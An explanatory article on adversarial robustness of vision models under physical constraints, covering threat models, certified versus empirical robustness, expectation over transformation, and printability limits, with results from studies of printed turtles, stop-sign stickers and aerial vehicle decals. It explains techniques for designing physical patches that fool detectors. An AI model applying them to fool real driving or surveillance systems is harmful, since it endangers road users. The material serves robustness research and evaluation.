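# What adversarial robustness claims guarantee when attacks must work in the physical world

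## What a robustness claim says and where physical limits enter it

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. Images are the best-studied case. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio, each with colleagues, independently found an effective way to compute such inputs, according to a guide to attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards agency. The method starts with a picture that the model classifies correctly and slightly changes the pixels in whatever direction makes a mistake more likely. The result often looks unchanged to a person. A model is adversarially robust to the extent that it still gives correct outputs when inputs are altered this way.

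Definitions of an adversarial example differ on whether the altered input must still resemble a valid one to a human. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) requires this resemblance. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) requires only that an attacker made the input on purpose to cause a mistake. The broader definition is more useful for objects in a street, because a garish sticker on a road sign may cause a camera system to misread the sign even if the sticker looks like nothing a road authority would put there.

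Early research mostly let the attacker edit the image file. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) describes this access to the model's input as hard to get in the real world. An attacker who wants to fool a camera at a crossing has to print, paint, wear or build something and rely on the camera to record it. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, distinguishes digital attacks, which change pixel values, from physical attacks, which change real-world signals such as road signs and flashlights.

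### The attacker behind the number

A robustness claim has no definite meaning without a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and means. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) counts the threat model as part of the defence itself, because without one, either no experiment could refute the claim or any experiment could.

Changing only the attacker's goal can considerably change the measured success of an attack. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) 3D-printed a toy turtle with a surface pattern meant to make an image classifier answer "rifle", and photographed it 100 times from many viewpoints. The classifier answered "rifle" in 82 photographs, gave another wrong answer in 16, and answered correctly in 2. The attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attack causes the intended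 error, is therefore 82% if the attacker needs the answer "rifle" and 98% if any wrong answer will do. For a 3D-printed baseball with a pattern meant to produce the answer "espresso", the two rates were 59% and 90%. The classifier labelled prints of both objects without the pattern correctly every time, so printing alone does not explain the errors.

An attacker who can inspect the model's inner workings is usually called white-box, and one who cannot is called black-box. Security researchers prefer to assume the worst about what an attacker knows. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) says that any convincing threat model should grant the attacker at least the model's architecture, its training algorithm and the ability to query it. The same assumption applies to physical attacks, because physical limits restrict an attacker's actions but not their knowledge. Someone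 who glues a sticker to a sign may have a full copy of the model at home.

A computer stores a colour image as a list of numbers, three for each pixel, which researchers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. A perturbation is the list of changes that the attacker makes to those numbers, and a norm is a way of measuring its size. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) lists the three norms in common use. L0 counts how many pixels change. L2 is the Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L∞ (L-infinity) is the largest change to any single value. A norm-bounded perturbation is one whose size, by the chosen norm, stays under a limit. For instance, an L∞ limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value in the image by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, or about 3% of the range.

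*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) used this set of allowed perturbations to formally define what the attacker can do. The attacker chooses perturbations from the set to maximise the model's error, and the defender trains a robust model by minimising that maximum error. Training on attacked inputs in this way is called adversarial training.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, use the corresponding yardstick, robust accuracy. In its ideal form this is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation in the set. Computing it exactly is intractable in general; with norm limits the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. So evaluators run the strongest attacks they have and report the share of inputs that the model still handles correctly. That number is an upper bound, since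 a better attack could always lower it. A certificate bounds the same quantity from the other side. It is a proof that no attack in a stated set can change the output for a given input, and the share of inputs that are correct and have such a proof can only understate the true figure:

certified share ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ share surviving the attacks tested

Croce and colleagues warn that the gap between the two ends can be wide, especially for models not trained for certification.

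*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) tabulates 186 defended models from the RobustBench ranking, the newest from 2024. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, the most robust model classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly, and 75.28% under attack at a limit of 8/255. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand classes, the best accuracy under attack is 62.12%, at the tighter limit of 4/255. Both models are also less accurate on clean images than the best undefended model, by 5.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 12.2 on ImageNet. Robust accuracy is an average over test images, so 75% means that for about one image in four, the model was wrong to begin with or the tests found a successful attack.

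### Two kinds of claim

Write A for the set of attacks that a threat model allows, and let s(a, x) be 1 if attack a causes the intended error on input x and 0 if it does not. A defence claim about x is then

for every a in A, s(a, x) = 0

and an attack claim is

for some a in A, s(a, x) = 1.

An attack claim and a defence claim are exact denials of each other, but they need very different evidence. One working attack proves an attack claim, while no number of failed attacks proves a defence claim, which is why Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal". Random testing is especially weak evidence for a defence. In their example, a system fails once in a billion trials, so a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, though a deliberate search may find it quickly.

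Realizable attacks, which the assumed attacker could carry out with physical objects or signals and without editing the image file, form a smaller set R within A. Limiting a paper's claim to these physical attacks strengthens a claim about an attack but weakens a claim about a defence. If some printed sticker in R fools a detector, then some edit in A fools it too, but the reverse doesn't always hold. If no edit in A fools the detector, then no sticker in R does either, but a detector that resists every sticker in R may still be fooled by other edits in A.

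The nesting also gives a simple test of published numbers. If R lies inside A, a model's true robustness against A cannot exceed its true robustness against R. Gilmer and colleagues call it hardness inversion when reported robustness is higher against a strictly more powerful attacker, and they treat it as a sign of an incomplete evaluation. One example would be a printed pattern that fools a model more often than unrestricted editing of the same photographs does, most likely because the digital attack was weak.

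All of this depends on R lying inside A. That is trivially true if A contains every possible image, but generally false if A is the set of norm-bounded perturbations.

### From the design to the decision

A realizable attack, such as a sticker meant to keep a car's camera from recognising a stop sign, must still work after a sequence of steps that a digital attack skips.

The attacker designs a pattern on a computer, where every pixel has the intended colour, and a printer then reproduces it imperfectly. Athalye and colleagues found that colour accuracy varied between 3D prints and had to allow for this error in their design. The attacker then places the pattern on a surface that may be curved or tilted and may be accessible only briefly. Wang and colleagues point out that physical attacks are confined to the object because the attacker cannot repaint the background, such as the sky. A sticker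 needs no further work from the attacker once it is in place. Sun, shade and dirt alter the light that leaves the sign. The lens and sensor turn that light into pixels, adding noise, and a distant sign occupies few pixels. Wang and colleagues also report that cameras tend to lose sharp contrasts between neighbouring dots of the pattern.

The model therefore receives a transformed version t(x′) of the pattern x′ that the attacker designed. The notation is from Athalye and colleagues, whose design method averages over many such transformations.

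A driving system typically passes the model's output to a tracker, which links detections across successive frames, and a separate part decides whether to brake. Suppose a sticker makes the detector miss the sign in 80% of single frames, and the tracker needs only one correct frame in ten. If the frames were independent, the car would miss the sign in all ten with probability 0.8¹⁰, about 11%. But the same sticker under nearly the same light tends to fail or succeed in runs, so the true probability is somewhere between 11% and 80% and cannot be calculated from the single-frame rate alone.

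The decision also affects later observations. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes robots as working in a closed loop, in which each action changes the observations available for the next one. If a car fails to brake, it gets closer to the sign, which then appears larger. This may give the detector another chance to recognize the sign, though perhaps too late for the car to respond.

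Experiments cover different parts of this chain. *RedPhys* (2026), a platform for testing models that guide physical systems, applies its attacks digitally to single images and counts errors at the level of the decision, a limitation its documentation acknowledges. It therefore omits fabrication and the camera at the start of the chain and physical harm at the end. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) covers the early links. The attacker controls the printer that produces voting ballots, and the test runs through six steps, from generating the altered ballot to classifying it with the target model. An attack can also start in the middle of the chain. *Safety in Embodied AI* mentions one that intercepts camera data before the operating system processes it. Printing and optics do not limit such an attack, and it is not realizable in the sense used here, even though its victim is a physical machine.

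System-level success means that the attack changes what the whole product does, for example by making a car fail to stop. Claims about system-level success matter most to the public and need the strongest evidence.

### Committing to one object

Even if fabrication, lighting and the lens were all perfect, a physical attacker would still be at a disadvantage because they must choose the object before knowing how the camera will view it.

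In the standard definitions the attacker chooses afresh for every image. Carlini and colleagues write the worst-case loss as an average, over inputs, of the maximum damage possible for each input. That is a per-image attack. A sticker, once printed, is a fixed-object attack: it must work in whatever images the camera then takes. Let v stand for a view (distance, angle, light and so on), E for the average over views, and s(a, v) for the success of object a in view v. Then

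maxₐ Eᵥ[s(a, v)] ≤ Eᵥ[maxₐ s(a, v)]

The left side is the success rate of the best single object, and the right side is the success rate of an attacker who may swap objects between views. In each view, any object a does no better than the best object for that view, so s(a, v) is at most the maximum of s(a′, v) over all objects a′. Averaging over views preserves the inequality. The right side does not depend on a, so the inequality also holds for the object with the highest average success rate. The two sides are equal only when a single object does as well in almost every view as the best object for that view.

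A small example makes the size of the gap plain. Three stickers each fool the model in one of three equally likely views.

| | From the left | From the front | From the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker 1 | fooled | correct | correct |
| Sticker 2 | correct | fooled | correct |
| Sticker 3 | correct | correct | fooled |

With the same model and set of stickers, an attacker who can change the sticker for each photograph succeeds in 100% of views, while one who must leave a single sticker in place succeeds in 33%, whichever sticker they choose.

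How much commitment weakens an attack depends on the model. *Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2018) studied the closest digital equivalent of a fixed object, a single perturbation that the attacker adds unchanged to every image. On CIFAR-10, one such perturbation cut an undefended network's accuracy from 95.2% to 9.2%, so commitment did little to weaken the attack. A network trained to resist fixed perturbations kept 91.8% accuracy against them, but only 17.21% when the attacker could compute a new perturbation for each image.

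The second pair of numbers shows that a fixed-object claim can badly mislead a reader who mistakes it for a per-image one. The reverse inference is safe because, as Shafahi and colleagues note, a fixed perturbation is a more constrained version of a per-image one. A model that resists every per-image attack within a limit therefore also resists every fixed perturbation within that limit. Their experiments involve no printing or change of viewpoint, so they test only the effect of committing to a fixed perturbation, not the other conditions that affect a real object.

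An attack that commits to a fixed perturbation may still succeed but need larger changes. The same paper reports that earlier work on fixed perturbations for ImageNet used changes of up to 10 steps out of 255, while changes as small as 2 are often enough for a per-image attack on an ordinary model. That difference matters to an attacker held to a small norm limit, but less to one using a sticker, who can make much larger changes.

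### Why a sticker falls outside the usual limits

Take a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size. It has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Under an L∞ limit of 8/255 each can move by at most 0.0314. The largest Euclidean size that such a perturbation can reach, with every value moved to the limit, is

0.0314 × √150,528 ≈ 12.2

Now put a sticker over 5% of the pixels and let it change each value there by 0.5, half the full range. It alters 0.05 × 150,528 ≈ 7,526 values, and its Euclidean size is

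0.5 × √7,526 ≈ 43.4

| | Norm-bounded change (8/255) | Sticker on 5% of the image |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed | up to 50,176 | about 2,509 |
| Largest change to one value | 0.031 | 0.5 |
| Euclidean size | at most 12.2 | 43.4 |

The sticker exceeds the per-value limit by a factor of about 16, and its Euclidean size is more than three times the maximum of 12.2 that this limit allows. Both ratios double at the 4/255 limit that RobustBench uses for ImageNet. The sticker would have to shrink to about 14 by 14 pixels to fit within the Euclidean maximum of 12.2, and it would still exceed the per-value limit by the same factor. The 5% coverage is in line with earlier work. *Busting the Paper Ballot* describes an attack on face recognition in which a glasses-shaped pattern covered about 6% of a 224 by 224 image.

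Neither set contains the other. A sticker can change pixels by more than 8/255, so a model certified against all changes up to that limit may still be fooled by any number of stickers. Faint noise across the whole picture, including the sky, can stay within the limit, but a sticker can't produce it, so a model certified against stickers may still be fooled by such noise. A model trained to resist one threat may also resist the other, but the guarantee doesn't imply this, so it has to be tested.

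Carlini and colleagues concede that robustness within a norm limit does not imply robustness under more realistic threat models, but they think it almost certain that a model that fails within the limit will also fail under realistic attacks. The first claim follows because realistic attacks can fall outside the norm limit. The second is a reasonable prediction about how models behave, but it needs evidence case by case. Athalye and colleagues built their 3D-printed turtle because perturbations from standard digital methods tended to stop working once viewpoint and lighting varied.

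Choosing another norm fixes only part of the mismatch. Gilmer and colleagues observe that the sticker attacks on stop signs are small only under L0, which ignores how strongly each pixel changes. Yet an L0 limit of 5% also allows 2,509 single dots scattered over the whole picture, which nobody could paste onto a sign. Movement is also a problem, because shifting a typical image sideways by one pixel looks subtle to a person but is a large change under any of these norms, and a camera on a moving car changes the image far more than that between frames.

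Small changes are the right model in some physical settings. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attacker would need changes that no human could detect, and found no compelling example. The ballot study comes close to one, because the malicious printer has to produce sheets that look exactly like empty ballots. Unlike a person putting a sticker on a stop sign, this attacker controls the entire printed surface and has a strong reason to keep the changes faint.

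### What the attacker controls, and what chance and the defender control

The inequality for fixed objects assumes that the attacker doesn't choose the view. This is true at the roadside, where the approaching driver determines the distance and angle. It is false at a door with a face-recognition camera, where the person wearing the patterned glasses chooses both and can step back and try again. In the example with three stickers, each sticker succeeds 33% of the time if the view is random and 100% of the time if the attacker chooses it.

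The same arithmetic applies to an experimenter who reports only the photograph that worked. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, therefore fix the patch and treat distance, angle, camera position and surroundings as conditions that are "not fully controlled by the adversary at test time". Where others report one success rate, they measure an operational envelope, the set of conditions θ, out of all those considered, in which the fixed patch succeeds:

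envelope = {θ in Θ : S(θ) = 1}

An average success rate may not show what this set contains. A patch that works half the time might work at every distance on alternate days, or always within five metres and never beyond. These are very different threats to a car that needs thirty metres to stop. A defender usually wants a guarantee to cover every view in the range, not just the average, because if cars miss a sign only from the left, some cars will still miss it.

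The defender's part of the system includes the camera (with its resolution and exposure), the model, the tracker and the braking rule. A threat model should specify which of these the attacker knows. Carlini and colleagues allow a defence to keep something secret only if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Random choices made anew for each image can qualify, but the defence's algorithm does not.

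Gilmer and colleagues note that the defender has a significant advantage if the attacker moves first. A printed pattern cannot change after installation, so an operator who finds it can collect photographs of it and retrain the model. Retraining helps against that pattern, but the attacker can print another one for the new model, so a claim about future attacks still has to cover the whole set of patterns the attacker could print.

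An attacker may also succeed without using any perturbation in the set. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the simplest way to hide a stop sign from a car is to knock it over. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. A certificate against stickers does not cover this attack. Wind also knocks signs over, so a safe car has to cope with a missing sign anyway.

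## Modelling the print, the scene and the camera

Until 2016 it was unclear whether a small change to an image file would still fool a classifier after someone printed and photographed the image. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio tested this in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2016), using an office printer and a phone. They attacked Inception v3, a standard ImageNet classifier, and printed the clean and attacked versions of each picture on the same sheet. They photographed the sheets by hand in ordinary indoor light, holding the phone roughly straight above the page. Software used markers in the corners of each sheet to crop every picture and warp it back to its original square before the classifier labelled it.

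Their measure is the destruction rate. It considers only pictures that the classifier labels correctly when clean and wrongly when attacked, and gives the share of them that the classifier labels correctly again after printing and photographing:

destruction rate = (right when clean, wrong when attacked, right again in the photograph) ÷ (right when clean, wrong when attacked)

They compared three ways of computing the change. The "fast" method takes one big step, moving every pixel value by the full limit in the direction that raises the model's error. The "basic iterative" method takes many small steps in such directions. The "least-likely class" method also takes small steps, but towards whichever answer the model considers least plausible. With a limit of 16 steps out of 255 and 102 randomly chosen pictures for each method, the results were:

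| Method | Accuracy on attacked files | Accuracy on photographs of attacked prints | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Least-likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

Printing reversed the ranking of the attack methods. The least-likely class method was by far the strongest on digital images but the weakest once they were printed, probably because it relies on exact combinations of pixel values that printing disturbs. An evaluator who picks the strongest digital attack and prints it may therefore miss a stronger physical attack.

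Fainter changes survived printing and photographing less often. At a limit of 2 steps, the process destroyed 61.1% of the fast method's successes. At a limit of 4 steps, the classifier correctly labelled 75.8% of photographs of prints altered by the least-likely class method, against 76.8% for photographs of clean prints, so the attack had almost no effect. Kurakin and colleagues also simulated parts of the process separately on 1,000 pictures. Changing brightness and contrast did little damage to the attacks, while blur, noise and JPEG compression could destroy 80% to 90% of the iterative methods' successes.

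An attacker could achieve at least these rates with prints seen from straight ahead, since nobody had designed the changes to survive being photographed. We can infer little from the rates about other views, because the cropping software removed most of the effect of distance and tilt.

### The argument from distance

A car's camera sees a road sign from many distances and angles. In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that this variation would defeat most physical attacks. They photographed stop signs from a car, altered the images to fool YOLO, a widely used object detector, and printed the cropped signs on A4 paper. To favour the attack, they let the fast method make large changes to pixel values, up to 51 out of 255. They then photographed the prints from two distances, equivalent to a few metres from a full-sized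 sign.

| Printed sign | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 65% | 28% |
| Fast method | 57% | 29% |
| Iterative method | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS method | 34% | 33% |

The iterative attack cut detection by more than half at half a metre but made no real difference at a metre and a half. In a road test, Lu and colleagues fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector mistook one attacked sign for a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in the rest. They concluded that a car taking a majority vote over successive frames would be safe.

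The figures at 1.5 m are weaker evidence than they appear, because the detector also missed 72% of the clean signs, so the attack could cause few additional misses. Greater distance sometimes helped the attack. When signs were altered with the fast method to fool a separate traffic-sign classifier, recognition fell from 47% at 0.5 m to 7% at 1.5 m, proportionally a much steeper fall than the clean signs' drop from 67% to 30%. Those patterns were coarser, and the team suggested that each pattern works best at a particular distance. They also acknowledged that their attack on the detector was not ideal, because it needlessly targeted outputs unrelated to stop signs.

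None of their attacks aimed to work from more than one view, and they asked whether anyone could build one that did. Athalye (2017) answered within days in *Robust adversarial inputs*. A standard attack had made Inception v3 classify a picture of a cat as a "desktop computer", but enlarging the picture by a factor of 1.002 restored the correct label. On an image 299 pixels wide, that zoom moves the edges by about a third of a pixel. Athalye then designed the change against many randomly rescaled copies at once, and it worked at all the intended scales. Adding random rotations, shifts and noise to the design produced an image that still fooled the classifier under those changes too.

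This settled the question for classifiers reading digital images, but not for detectors or printed signs. In October, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran two standard detectors on another group's photographs and video of altered stop signs. The signs had fooled classifiers that saw a tight crop of 32 by 32 pixels, but the detectors found them about as well as ordinary stop signs. A detector has to locate the sign itself and never frames it exactly, so the pattern's position in the frame varies. Lu and colleagues suspected that this variation breaks the attack, and wrote that there was no evidence that anyone could build a pattern to fool a detector. By December, three of them had built some. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) reports physical objects that fool detectors,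 though only with large changes to the objects' appearance.

The dispute ended in a trade-off, in which a pattern that works from a wider range of views has to be more visible. Faint patterns computed for one view rarely work once the camera moves, as the early papers reported, but the hope that this would protect cars from every pattern was mistaken.

### Designing for many views at once

The general form of Athalye's method is expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye and colleagues used for their 3D-printed turtle. An ordinary targeted attack on an image x looks for an altered image x′ that maximises the probability P the model gives to the attacker's chosen answer y, while staying close to x:

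maximise log P(y | x′), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

EOT puts a random transformation t between the attacker's design and the model. The transformation might rotate the image, darken it, or render it on the surface of an object. The attacker picks a distribution T of such transformations and maximises the average over it:

maximise E[log P(y | t(x′))], subject to E[d(t(x′), t(x))] ≤ ε, with t drawn from T

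The limit on visibility also becomes an average, of the distance between the original and altered versions after the transformation, as the model receives them. This matters most for solid objects, where x is a flat sheet of colour that the computer wraps around a shape. A change on the underside of the turtle affects only the views that show it. The team measured the distance d in LAB, a colour space in which equal distances look about equally large to people.

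Nobody can calculate the average exactly, so the computer estimates it by sampling:

1. Draw a batch of random transformations, and apply each of them to the current design.
2. Feed the results to the model and score the design. The score is the average log-probability of the target answer minus a penalty for visible change, which replaces the strict limit ε. Work out how a small change in each pixel of the design would alter this score.
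3. Move the design a little in the direction that raises the score.
4. Bring any impossible pixel values back into range and repeat with fresh transformations.

The second step requires tracing the effect of a colour on the design through to the rendered picture. For a fixed pose and lighting, each pixel of the picture is a weighted sum of pixels in the texture, so the whole rendering has the form

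picture = Mx + b

where M records how much each texture pixel contributes to each picture pixel, and b holds the background. The team modified an ordinary 3D renderer to output M and b for each pose. The effect on the texture is then the transpose of M times the effect on the picture, which is a simple calculation. Texture pixels that are out of sight in a pose have zero weight in M and get no update from it. New poses are slow to compute, so the team used batches of 40 and reused up to 80% of each batch in the next step.

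They tested the method in three settings of increasing difficulty. The first was flat digital images. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet pictures, each with a random target answer, and tried each under 1,000 random transformations. On average, the classifier gave the target answer 96.4% of the time. The second was simulated solid objects. They made 200 textures, 20 for each of ten objects, and rendered each in 100 random poses. The average success rate was 83.4%, with a standard deviation of 21.7 points and a long tail of textures that did much worse. The third was the printed turtle and baseball, with the 82% and 59% rates given earlier.

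Under the same random transformations, the classifier correctly labelled only 70.0% of the unaltered digital versions of the flat images and 68.8% of those of the rendered objects. The transformations themselves therefore caused some errors, but they produced the target label only 0.01% of the time, so chance does not explain the attack's success. For the turtle, the most common answers after "rifle" were "revolver" and "holster".

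### What the chosen distribution leaves out

For a real object, nobody knows the true distribution of views, lights and print errors. Athalye and colleagues call the distribution they used a proxy, and state that their method gives no guarantees outside it. For the printed objects, they varied light levels between half and double the original, scaled each colour channel by a random factor between 0.7 and 1.3 to simulate print errors, and allowed the object to rotate freely. They varied camera distance only from 2.5 to 3.0 units, a factor of 1.2.

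That last range matters for the argument about cars. Lu and colleagues' two distances differed by a factor of 3, but if a car's camera first detects a sign at 60 metres and the car passes it at 6, the distance shrinks by a factor of 10. The turtle experiment showed that one object can fool a classifier from almost any side, but it did not test whether one pattern can work over a car's whole approach.

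A wider distribution usually makes the attack harder. Athalye and colleagues found that an attack needs a smaller change to withstand rotation alone than to withstand rotation, shifting and rescaling together, and that no pattern works if the distribution is wide enough. The choice of T can therefore distort tests of a defence. If the evaluator's T is too narrow, the pattern fails as soon as the camera moves. If it is too wide, the pattern is weaker than it could be because it was also built for views that never occur. Both mistakes make the defence look better than it is. Researchers have since compared the separate components of EOT in reconstructed scenes to see which ones matter.

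A high average can hide total failure from some views. The formula also averages the logarithm of a probability, so it doesn't directly maximise the average success rate. Suppose one design gives the target answer a probability of 0.9 in nine views and 0.001 in the tenth, for an average log-probability of −0.79. A second design gives the target 0.48 in all ten views, for an average of −0.73, so it scores higher. But if some other answer has the remaining 0.52, the second design succeeds in no view, while the first succeeds in nine out of ten. Evaluators therefore have to count successes view by view.

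### Colours a printer can make and details a camera can see

EOT treats print errors as random noise. Another approach is to steer the design towards colours that the printer can reproduce. In 2016, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, in *Accessorize to a Crime*, printed patterned glasses frames to fool face recognition, and introduced the non-printability score for this purpose. Take a list P of printable colours, each written as three numbers for red, green and blue. The score of a colour c is the product of its distances to all the colours on the list:

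NPS(c) = ∏ |c − p|, over all p in P

If c exactly matches a printable colour, one factor is zero, so the product is zero. A pattern's score is the sum of these products over its pixels. The attacker adds a weighted version of this score to the quantity the optimiser minimises.

With only black and white on the list, a medium grey scores 0.87 × 0.87 = 0.75 and pure red scores 1 × 1.41 = 1.41. Adding a slightly darker red, at a distance of 0.1 from pure red, lowers pure red's score to 0.14. Because the score depends so heavily on the list, scores from different lists are not comparable. The score is also only a penalty, so the optimiser will keep an unprintable colour if it helps the attack enough.

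Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, point out that studies typically compute the non-printability score from a generic list of colours instead of measuring the colours their own printer produces. A low score then shows only that a hypothetical printer with the listed colours could make the pattern.

Fine detail is the other thing that gets lost. The usual remedy is a total variation penalty, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, a study of attacks on robots, write it as

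TV(x) = Σ √[(x(i, j) − x(i+1, j))² + (x(i, j) − x(i, j+1))²]

where x(i, j) is the pixel in row i and column j. A black-and-white checkerboard of 100 by 100 pixels scores about 13,900. A square of the same size that is black on one half and white on the other scores about 100, with the same amount of ink. Raising the weight of this penalty from 0.5 to 100 cut the share of fine detail in Huang and colleagues' patches from 0.283 to 0.004.

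How much detail reaches the camera depends on distance, and the arithmetic is simple. If a pattern has R dots across a width of s metres, and each camera pixel covers g metres of the surface, then the number of dots that fall within one pixel is

ρ = Rg ÷ s

In the aerial study, a decal 2 metres wide was 256 dots across, and each camera pixel covered 5.6 centimetres, or about 7.2 dots. The camera therefore records the decal's 65,536 dots as roughly 36 by 36 pixels, each an average of about 50 dots. Doubling the height halves the decal's width in pixels. Against the segmentation model that Shrestha and colleagues used for the design, a simulated decal seen from almost straight above succeeded in 69.1% of views from 19 to 30 metres up, and in 3.6% from 50 to 63 metres. This loss of detail is also consistent with Lu and colleagues' results, in which fine patterns stopped working with distance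 and a coarse one worked better.

### Printable decals seen from the air

In the aerial study, Shrestha and colleagues built these limits into the design of their decals and measured how much each one weakened the attack. They assumed an attacker who prints a flat decal and sticks it on top of a vehicle to hide the vehicle from a drone overhead. They rendered the scenes in a simulated city, designed the decals on seven vehicles, and tested them on 2,534 views of three others. An attack counts as a success if a model detects the vehicle in the clean image but misses it once the decal is added.

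They tested eleven models: four detectors, which draw boxes around objects, and seven segmentation models, which label every pixel. One of the segmentation models takes text instructions and was tested with three wordings, making thirteen victim conditions in total. The attacker had full access to one segmentation model, SegFormer-B0, and one detector, RetinaNet. Success against the rest depended on transfer.

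The decals had to satisfy one of five sets of constraints, each adding to the one before:

| Level | What the decal must satisfy |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing: any pixel values |
| 1 | No detail too fine for the camera |
| 2 | Also smooth, except along the edges of a reference design |
| 3 | Also limited to a palette of inks |
| 4 | Also close in colour to the reference design, a cargo marking |

With decals 1.2 metres wide, success against SegFormer-B0 fell from 4.2% at level 0 to 0.1% at level 4, while the number of values the optimiser could choose fell from 196,608 to 378. With 2-metre decals seen from nearly overhead, success fell from 55.5% to 22.3%, even though the constrained decal got twice as many optimisation steps. Level 4 adds the reference design's own colours to the palette, so the sets of allowed designs are not quite as neatly nested as described. Comparing level 0 with level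 4 is still sound, because level 0 includes every design allowed at the other levels.

Every test also had a control, the plain cargo marking at the same size. Subtracting the control's success rate from the decal's gives the net success, the part due to the optimised pattern. For example, the detector FCOS lost 5.3% of vehicles under a decal limited to printable colours and 4.9% under the plain marking, a net success of 0.4 percentage points. No detector's net success exceeded 2.6 points.

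The decal's measured gain also depends on the choice of control. Against SegFormer-B0, the printable decal succeeded 12.7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the plain marking and 8.2% for a plain grey square of the same size. The decal gained 12.6 points over the marking but only 4.5 over the square, so a blank panel would achieve much of the same effect against this model.

To find out which colours were printable, the team printed a chart of 216 evenly spaced colours and scanned it. The colours came back on average 46% less saturated than requested. The typical error was 14.4 on a standard scale of colour difference, where a difference of about 1 is just visible. They then designed two kinds of decal with identical settings apart from the ink palette. One used evenly spaced colours from the full range of a screen (the colour cube), and the other used colours measured from the chart. Each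 design started from three different random seeds. The average success rates on the six segmentation models with a fixed list of classes were:

| Model | Plain marking | Colour-cube decal | Measured-colour decal | Seed ranges separate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101 | 17.3% | 65.5% | 77.5% | yes |
| FCN-R50 | 1.2% | 18.7% | 21.3% | no |
| SegFormer-B0 | 0.1% | 10.6% | 14.7% | yes |
| UPerNet-ConvNeXt-T | 1.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% | no |
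| UPerNet-Swin-T | 0.3% | 3.7% | 3.5% | no |
| SegFormer-B2 | 0.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% | yes |

Limiting the attacker to colours that the printer can make raised success on three of the six models, by 12 points on DeepLabv3, 4 on SegFormer-B0 and half a point on SegFormer-B2. DeepLabv3 found only 27% of the vehicles in the clean pictures, so its rates describe a small and possibly unusual part of the test set. But on the text-guided model, the colour-cube decal was about 12 points stronger under both wordings that gave a usable rate. It was also reliably stronger on two of the detectors, by 1 to 2 points.

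A single run would have misled the team. The measured colours did better on all six models in the table with the first seed, but on only three after the team repeated the design twice.

### Why a tighter constraint can appear to help the attacker

The gain on three models may not be the hardness inversion that Gilmer and colleagues treat as a warning sign. Removing options should never help an attacker who makes the best use of the rest, but this rule applies only when one set of attacks contains the other. Shrestha and colleagues never show that one ink set contains the other, and the way they built the sets suggests that neither does. The colour cube is an evenly spaced grid, and the printer turns a bright red on the grid into a duller red that is not on it. Switching to the measured palette therefore takes some colours away from the optimiser and gives it others.

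Their follow-up tests support this reading. They designed eleven more decals for SegFormer-B0 to see why the measured palette worked well. Raising the saturation to the level of the colour cube made no difference (14.2% success against 15.1%), and varying the number of inks from 3 to 32 showed no trend. But three palettes with random hues, which matched the measured one in number of inks and roughly in lightness and saturation, gave success rates of 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6%. The particular colours available to the optimiser evidently matter a great deal, though nobody has explained why. The measured palette may have been a lucky draw for some of the models. The usual order returns when the printable decals are compared with a set that does contain them. Over the full test set, a decal with no limits on its pixels succeeded 26.5% of the time against SegFormer-B0, and the printable one 12.7%.

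A weak search can produce the same illusion even when the sets are properly nested, because the larger set contains better attacks that take longer to find. When the team ran the optimiser for only 400 steps, success peaked at level 2, which suggested that a moderate constraint helps. They no longer saw this peak at 3,000 steps, the budget for their main comparison.

A model can also look robust because the attack was poorly optimised. In a test with full access to UPerNet-Swin-T, the first decal succeeded 0.5% of the time, barely more than the plain marking's 0.3%. The optimiser's error rose during the run when it should have fallen. After the team changed the attack's objective and how it chose inks, the success rate was 5.9%. Someone who saw only the first result might have wrongly concluded that the model's architecture made it immune.

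The table also reports a different measure from the one the optimiser improves. The optimiser used the combined scores of SegFormer-B0 and RetinaNet on seven vehicles. The largest gain from measured colours was on DeepLabv3, and neither that model nor the vehicles in that test were used in the optimisation. The rule for nested sets holds only for one fixed measure of success, and an optimiser that does better on its own measure may do worse on another.

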